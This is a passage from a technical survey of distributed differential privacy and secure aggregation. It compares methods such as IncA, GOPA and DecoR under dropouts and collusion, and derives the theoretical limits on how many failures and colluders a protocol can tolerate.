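IncA's designers compared it with GOPA and CorDP-DME, another method with shared terms. CorDP-DME keeps the variance of these terms as low as its guarantee permits, but every participant must share a term with every other, and there is no repair step. The simulations used 200 participants with random values between 0 and 1, an epsilon of 0.2, a delta of 0.00001 and 10% colluders. Between 5% and 20% of the participants left permanently at random times. IncA and GOPA each used 20 messages per participant.

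| Method | Mean squared error with dropouts |
|---|---|
| IncA | Lowest in every test |
| GOPA, one person lost during the repair | Close to IncA |
| GOPA, a quarter or half of the dropouts during the repair | Much higher |
| CorDP-DME | Highest |

The result for CorDP-DME is striking because its participants sent far more messages and the calculation left out the error from missing data. GOPA's result depends on almost everyone staying through a repair period, which a designer can't count on if a power cut or network failure is still spreading.

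In the same tests, IncA did better with 20 steps than with 10. Sending to one partner per step gave slightly lower errors than sending to three or five.

The tests set the cancelling noise for IncA and GOPA to the largest amount that any of 1,000 simulated runs required. A new run would need more about once in 1,000 times, which is too often for the stated delta of one in 100,000. Participants have to choose the amount before they know who will leave or collude, so a real system would need more cancelling noise, and its error under dropout would be higher than in these tests. The ranking may still hold, since the tests set the noise for both methods in the same way.

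Secure aggregation with ordinary noise shares is still more accurate than IncA if a reliable server is available. In tests with 200 people and up to 20% dropouts, IncA's error was higher, grew faster and varied more. One reason is that people can still drop out while the group adds up the final numbers.

IncA took less time than secure aggregation when each person contributed fewer than 100,000 numbers, partly because nobody had to wait for a server. But the measurements left out network delays, and IncA used 60 rounds of messages in that test. It also sent much more data than secure aggregation when each person contributed more than about 100 numbers, because participants can't replace its messages with short seeds. For a model with a million 32-bit parameters, each participant would send about 240 megabytes over those 60 rounds.

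Colluders who break the rules can ruin IncA's result, but they don't weaken privacy as long as honest participants choose for themselves whom to send to.

### Cancelling noise in model training

Decentralised training repeats this kind of averaging many times. In DecoR, each participant calculates an update to their copy of the model and limits its size. They add independent noise and a term shared with each neighbour, then average their copy with the neighbours' copies. The shared terms at least partly cancel in the average, but the independent noise remains.

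Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, improve the calculation of the privacy loss from such training. They use f-differential privacy, which describes an adversary trying to tell whether the data come from D or D′. For each rate of false alarms the adversary accepts, a function f gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections. Gaussian noise has the function

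f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where α is the false-alarm rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation.

In the running example, μ is 0.1. An adversary who accepts a 5% false alarm rate detects a person's data 6.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. After 100 independent releases about the same person, μ is 1 and the detection rate is 26%. Keeping the whole function avoids the losses that accumulate when a designer summarises each round with a looser bound and adds up the bounds.

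Li and colleagues extend this method to shared noise by requiring the guarantee to hold while a specified set of shared secrets stays hidden. For the same noise, they report consistently smaller epsilons than earlier calculations based on Rényi differential privacy, another measure of privacy loss. A designer can therefore add less noise for the same guarantee and train a more accurate model. The shared terms are still vulnerable to collusion and dropout, because a colluding neighbour reveals its secrets and DecoR assumes that everyone takes part in every step.

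In DecoR, only neighbours can cancel each other's noise, which limits cancellation in a network with few links. CorN-DSGD, by Rodio and colleagues, instead searches for the noise covariance matrix R that leaves the least noise after averaging while keeping every diagonal entry of R⁻¹ below a limit. In experiments, it cancelled more noise than DecoR and produced better models, especially in weakly connected networks. Some independent noise has to remain, because otherwise all the noise could cancel and expose the participants' data.

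In the basic version, each participant generates their part of the noise from the same random seed. Like any shared seed, this protects against an outside eavesdropper but not against a colluding participant.

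## How many failures any protocol can tolerate

Larger noise shares, recovery steps and cancelling terms let a protocol tolerate more failures, but only up to a point. Independent noise becomes as inaccurate as local noise when few honest participants remain. Secret sharing fails when the colluders hold enough shares to reconstruct the secrets by themselves. If the adversary sees every message and has unlimited computing power, a private total has a large error even when no participant fails. These limits depend on different assumptions, so a design that avoids one can still be subject to another.

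### When few honest shares remain

With equal Gaussian shares, the n − t − s rule makes the standard deviation grow with √(n/h), where h is the smallest number of honest survivors the designer allows for. Unequal shares can't improve on this if anyone may fail. Let vᵢ be the variance of participant i's noise, and V the smallest total variance that meets the privacy target. Any group of h people may be the only honest ones left, so the variances in every such group must add up to at least V. Each person belongs to a fraction h/n of the groups. Averaging over all groups gives

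(h/n) · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ≥ V,

so the total variance is at least V · n/h. Equal Gaussian shares already reach this minimum, which for a single survivor is the variance of local noise.

This argument assumes that each participant draws their noise independently and knows its value, and that nobody corrects the noise afterwards. Removing surplus noise once the dropouts are known reverses the part of the increase caused by dropouts. The limit disappears if several servers compute the noise jointly and nobody knows its value. The limit matters less if the designer can identify participants who won't fail, such as ten large hospitals in a network of 1,000 clinics, because only those ten have to add noise.

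### Recovering the total without helping the colluders

Suppose any k pieces recover a secret. The survivors need at least k pieces between them, so k can be at most n − s. The colluders must hold fewer than k, so t must be below k. Both conditions can hold only if

s + t < n.

With 100 colluders among 1,000 participants, up to 899 people can drop out, provided that k is 101.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) proves that this limit applies to any protocol in which participants exchange keys, send masked data and then help the server remove the masks, whether or not it uses secret sharing. Suppose 900 people could drop out of the last step. The server would then need to be able to finish with help from any 100 people, and those could be the 100 colluders. They could work out their replies for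 any list of participants, so they could compute one total with Ana and another without her, and subtract to get her contribution. The proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that the adversary has unlimited computing power.

Only dropouts during the recovery step count towards this limit. All participants but one may fail to send their data, and those who fail to send it can still help with the recovery. But a protocol can meet this standard without protecting anyone, because if a total covers only Ana and the 100 colluders, they can work out her answer unless the total contains enough noise.

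The limit gives little information about how much data people must send, which Zhu and colleagues also work out. If 200 people are missing from the recovery step in the running example, each of the other 800 must send only 1/700 as much data in that step as in the first message. Earlier schemes designed for the worst case need about 90 times as much data in total. Zhu and colleagues prove that their figure is the minimum in all but a few cases.

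They also prove that every protocol needs the recovery step, even when everyone answers. If the masked messages alone revealed the full total, a server that had already recovered the total without Ana could wait for her late message and learn the total with her as well.

Key exchange requires the most communication. Each participant sends every other participant as many numbers as its own data contain. With 1,000 participants and a million 32-bit parameters, that is about 4 gigabytes per person, and no scheme with the same guarantees can halve it. The construction also needs data whose length is divisible by every whole number up to n − t, the number of participants minus the number of colluders. Six numbers are enough for five participants and two colluders, but with 1,000 participants and 100 colluders, the shortest such length has 390 digits. A real system would therefore have to plan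 for a few possible numbers of dropouts instead of all of them.

Relays between the phones and the server make the limit stricter, because a failed relay cuts off all its phones. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of relays sure to survive, times the number of phones sure to survive at each, must exceed the number of colluders, t. Suppose 1,000 phones use ten relays. If at least eight relays and 80 phones at each of them stay, the product is 640, so a protocol can tolerate 100 colluders. If the designer can count on only one relay with 80 phones, the product is 80, and no protocol of this kind can tolerate 100 colluders.

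### When colluders or the server lie

The condition s + t < n assumes that colluders stay and answer correctly. If colluders may also refuse to answer, the honest survivors must hold enough pieces by themselves, so their number, n − s − t, must exceed t.

False pieces do more damage if nobody can recognise them. To hide a secret from t colluders, participants put it in a curve that t + 1 points determine. The colluders can make up points that fit a different curve, and that curve can also pass through up to t honest points. It therefore matches as many as 2t points. The true curve matches all the honest ones, so it stands out only if

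n − s − t > 2t, or s + 3t < n.

A designer who can't tell in advance how participants will fail has to treat every failure as a possible lie. The protocol then works only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. This one-third limit for Byzantine faults applies to Dwork and colleagues' joint coin flipping. The limit isn't universal, because participants who can check each piece against a published commitment can discard the false ones. A false piece then does no more harm than a missing one.

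A malicious server that sends out conflicting lists of survivors needs k pieces of each of Ana's two secrets, or 2k in all. Each honest participant gives it one kind of piece, while a colluder gives it both, so it can collect at most

(n − t) + 2t = n + t

pieces. This is why *Dordis* requires 2k to exceed n + t. Since k can't exceed n − s either, the two conditions together give

2s + t < n.

Each dropout therefore uses up twice as much of the budget as a colluder.

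The table applies these conditions to 1,000 participants and 100 colluders. The last column assumes Gaussian shares large enough that the few honest people left after that many dropouts would still add enough noise.

| What can happen besides dropouts | Condition | Most dropouts | Standard deviation of the count if nobody fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders pool what they know | s + t < n | 899 | 316 |
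| Colluders withhold pieces or send false ones that others can detect | s + 2t < n | 799 | 31.5 |
| Colluders send false pieces that nobody can detect individually | s + 3t < n | 699 | 22.3 |
| The server sends different lists, and colluders help it | 2s + t < n | 449 | 14.9 |

The noise becomes useless long before the cryptography fails when the parties are honest but curious, but with a lying server the cryptography fails first, while the count is still fairly accurate.

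### When the server sees every message

The statistical limits apply even if nobody drops out and everyone follows the protocol. They concern an adversary with unlimited computing power, from whom encryption hides nothing.

Chan, Shi and Song proved in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation* (2012) that if participants communicate only with the server, the error is at least of the order of √n, however many messages they exchange. To see why, suppose 1,000 people each answer yes or no by flipping a fair coin. With an epsilon of 0.34 and a delta of zero, everything the server sees can change the odds that any one person said yes by a factor of at most 1.4. From the server's point of view, the probability that this person said yes therefore stays between 0.416 and 0.584, and the variance of their answer is at least 0.243.

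Participants draw their random numbers separately and the server sees all their messages, so the answers remain independent given those messages. Their variances therefore add up, to a total of at least 243. However the server combines the messages, its typical error is at least √243, or about 15.6. Laplace noise from a trusted server would give an error of 4.2 at the same epsilon. With a million people, the lower limit on the error is 493, while the trusted server's error is still 4.2.

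*Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011; first presented in 2008) showed that for small epsilons, the error of protocols with few rounds is of the order of √n/ε. The proof compares a population in which everyone says no with one in which each person says yes with probability about 1/(ε√n). In the running example, ignoring constants, that probability is 9.3%, which gives 93 yeses on average. Each person's messages give only slight evidence about which population is real, and some of that evidence favours the wrong one. Over 1,000 people, the combined evidence changes the odds by a factor of about 3, so the server can't reliably tell 93 yeses from none. Randomised response already has an error of about 93 at this epsilon, so little improvement on it is possible without changing the assumptions.

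### How many private links a network needs

Beimel and colleagues also cover participants who talk to each other over channels that nobody can tap. Their theorem assumes a delta of zero, an epsilon of at most 1, and a fixed pattern of who contacts whom. The protocol must protect everyone against any coalition of up to t participants. If it has ℓ rounds and sends at most

n(t + 1)/4

messages, then with constant probability its error is at least of the order of

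√n / (ε · ℓ · √(log ℓ)).

For 1,000 participants and 100 colluders, the threshold is 25,250 messages.

The proof depends on participants with few contacts. Suppose Ana exchanges messages with at most t others. They could all be colluding, and together they see everything she sends or receives. Her messages must therefore protect her privacy on their own, as if she were sending them directly to an untrusted server.

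With n(t + 1)/4 messages, the network has at most that many links. Each link has two ends, so at most half of the participants can have more than t contacts. The other half, like Ana, have at most t contacts each. If everyone with more than t contacts answers no, the protocol is counting n/2 people with local noise, so the limit for the untrusted server applies.

The threshold is close to the best possible. Beimel and colleagues cite an older protocol by Chor and Kushilevitz that computes a sum with roughly twice as many messages, 50,500 in the running example. With that many, each participant can share a mask with 101 others, so 100 colluders can't know all of Ana's masks. Adding noise to such a sum gives an error of order 1/ε, which doesn't grow with n.

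GOPA keeps the error small with only 10,000 links among 1,000 participants, or 20 partners each. This doesn't break the rule, because GOPA draws the partners at random and its delta covers the small chance that someone's partners all fail. An adversary who could choose the colluders after seeing the links could isolate Ana by choosing just her 20 partners.

For the same reason, two servers are enough if they don't collude. Ana has only two contacts, but the adversary controls at most one of them.

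### When two organisations hold the data

Two hospitals can accurately estimate their combined number of patients, because each can add noise to its own count and publish it. Counting matches between their records is harder. Suppose one hospital knows which of n people took a drug, the other knows which of them had a stroke, and they want to know how many took the drug and had a stroke.

*The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011) proves that if each hospital has to protect its records from the other, the error is at least of the order of √n / log n. This bound applies when privacy must hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power and delta is zero or well below 1/n. With a trusted third party, the error wouldn't grow with n.

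Their proof again relies on what remains uncertain after the last message. Given the messages exchanged, the two hospitals' records are independent, and each entry is still hard to predict even from all the others in the same list. McGregor and colleagues show that if you count the matches between two such lists and divide by a number close to √n, the remainder is almost equally likely to take any value. Neither hospital can therefore estimate the count with an error much smaller than √n. Randomised response has an error of the order of √n/ε, so the bound is nearly tight.

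For some other statistics, the error must grow in proportion to n, even though one person can change the true value by at most 1. McGregor and colleagues prove this only for a delta of zero. In an earlier version, they also claimed it for small positive deltas, but another researcher found a counterexample to a step in the proof.

### How encryption avoids the statistical limits

These limits concern what the messages determine, even if no one could compute it in practice. An encrypted answer and the public key usually determine the answer, so encryption doesn't protect it from an adversary with unlimited time. A real server can't decrypt the answer, and the limits don't apply to what such a server can compute.

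In an example from Beimel and colleagues, the participants create a key that can decrypt only if all of them cooperate. Each adds a share of Gaussian noise to their value, encrypts the result and sends it to one participant, who adds up the encrypted values. Everyone then helps to decrypt the total. With 1,000 people, this takes a few thousand messages and withstands 500 colluders. A protocol with few rounds that aims for similar accuracy against colluders with unlimited computing power would need more than 125,250 messages. However, a single dropout blocks the decryption. A threshold key would fix this but would again require s + t < n.

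Common secure aggregation protocols depend just as heavily on limits to an attacker's computing power. Someone who stored the messages and broke the key exchange years later could remove the masks.

### Correlated noise prepared in advance

*Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues, 2026) proves that participants can send noisy values straight to an untrusted server and still get a total almost as accurate as the best a trusted server could publish. The privacy guarantee has a delta of zero and holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Earlier work had achieved this accuracy with Gaussian noise, which needs a positive delta.

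The 1,000 noise values form a point in a space with 1,000 directions, only one of which changes their sum. Pathegama and colleagues allocate nearly all of epsilon to that direction. There they use staircase noise, which has a density that falls in steps and is optimal for a trusted server. They can add as much noise as they like in the other 999 directions, because it cancels in the total.

If the sum gets 0.33 of a total epsilon of 0.34, its noise is only about 3% larger than the best central noise. The remaining 0.01 has to cover 999 directions, which requires so much noise that each person's message has a standard deviation of about 141,000.

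This doesn't contradict the older limits, which assume that participants draw their random numbers independently and that any later coordination happens in messages the adversary can see. In the new design, the participants correlate their noise before they contact the server, in a way the server never sees, so their answers are not independent given the messages. The server can therefore learn a great deal about the sum of all the answers while learning almost nothing about Ana's or Ben's.

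The effect of collusion depends on how participants get their noise. Suppose a trusted dealer draws all 1,000 noise values and gives each person only their own. Pathegama and colleagues show that Ana then keeps the full privacy guarantee even if the server knows everyone else's answers and noise values, because the other 999 noise values reveal hers only to within the noise in the total. If the shares were instead drawn independently, each would have to be as large as local noise to withstand 999 colluders.

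The dealer, however, knows Ana's value and could collude with the server to reveal her answer. If the server publishes the count, the dealer can subtract the noise alone, as can the semi-trusted server that draws noise for others.

Without a dealer, participants have to create the correlations themselves. If they use pairwise terms that cancel plus small independent shares, colluders know their own terms and shares, so the n − t − s rule applies again. If they rely on untappable channels instead of encryption, they also need enough links to satisfy Beimel and colleagues' theorem. Pathegama and colleagues leave secure generation of the correlated values to future work, and note that staircase noise generally can't be split into independent shares. A joint computation could produce the values without anyone seeing them all, but it could instead add hidden noise directly to the total.

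As with other cancelling noise, dropouts ruin the total but don't weaken anyone's privacy. One missing message leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 141,000 in a count that can't exceed 1,000. The construction adds more noise than it needs, and a tighter calculation reduces the standard deviation about 32-fold, to around 4,500. Also splitting epsilon equally between the sum and the other directions lowers the error from one missing person to about 260, which is still worse than the 93 from randomised response.

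The dealer could repair the total by revealing the missing person's noise value. This is safe for everyone else, since the guarantee already allows the server to know other people's noise. But if the missing person's message arrives late, the server can read their answer. If the participants instead hold the dealer's values in secret-shared pieces, enough participants must remain to recover the missing value, so the cryptographic limit applies again.

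The theorem covers any number of participants, but Pathegama and colleagues' simulations have only two, and neither of them drops out.
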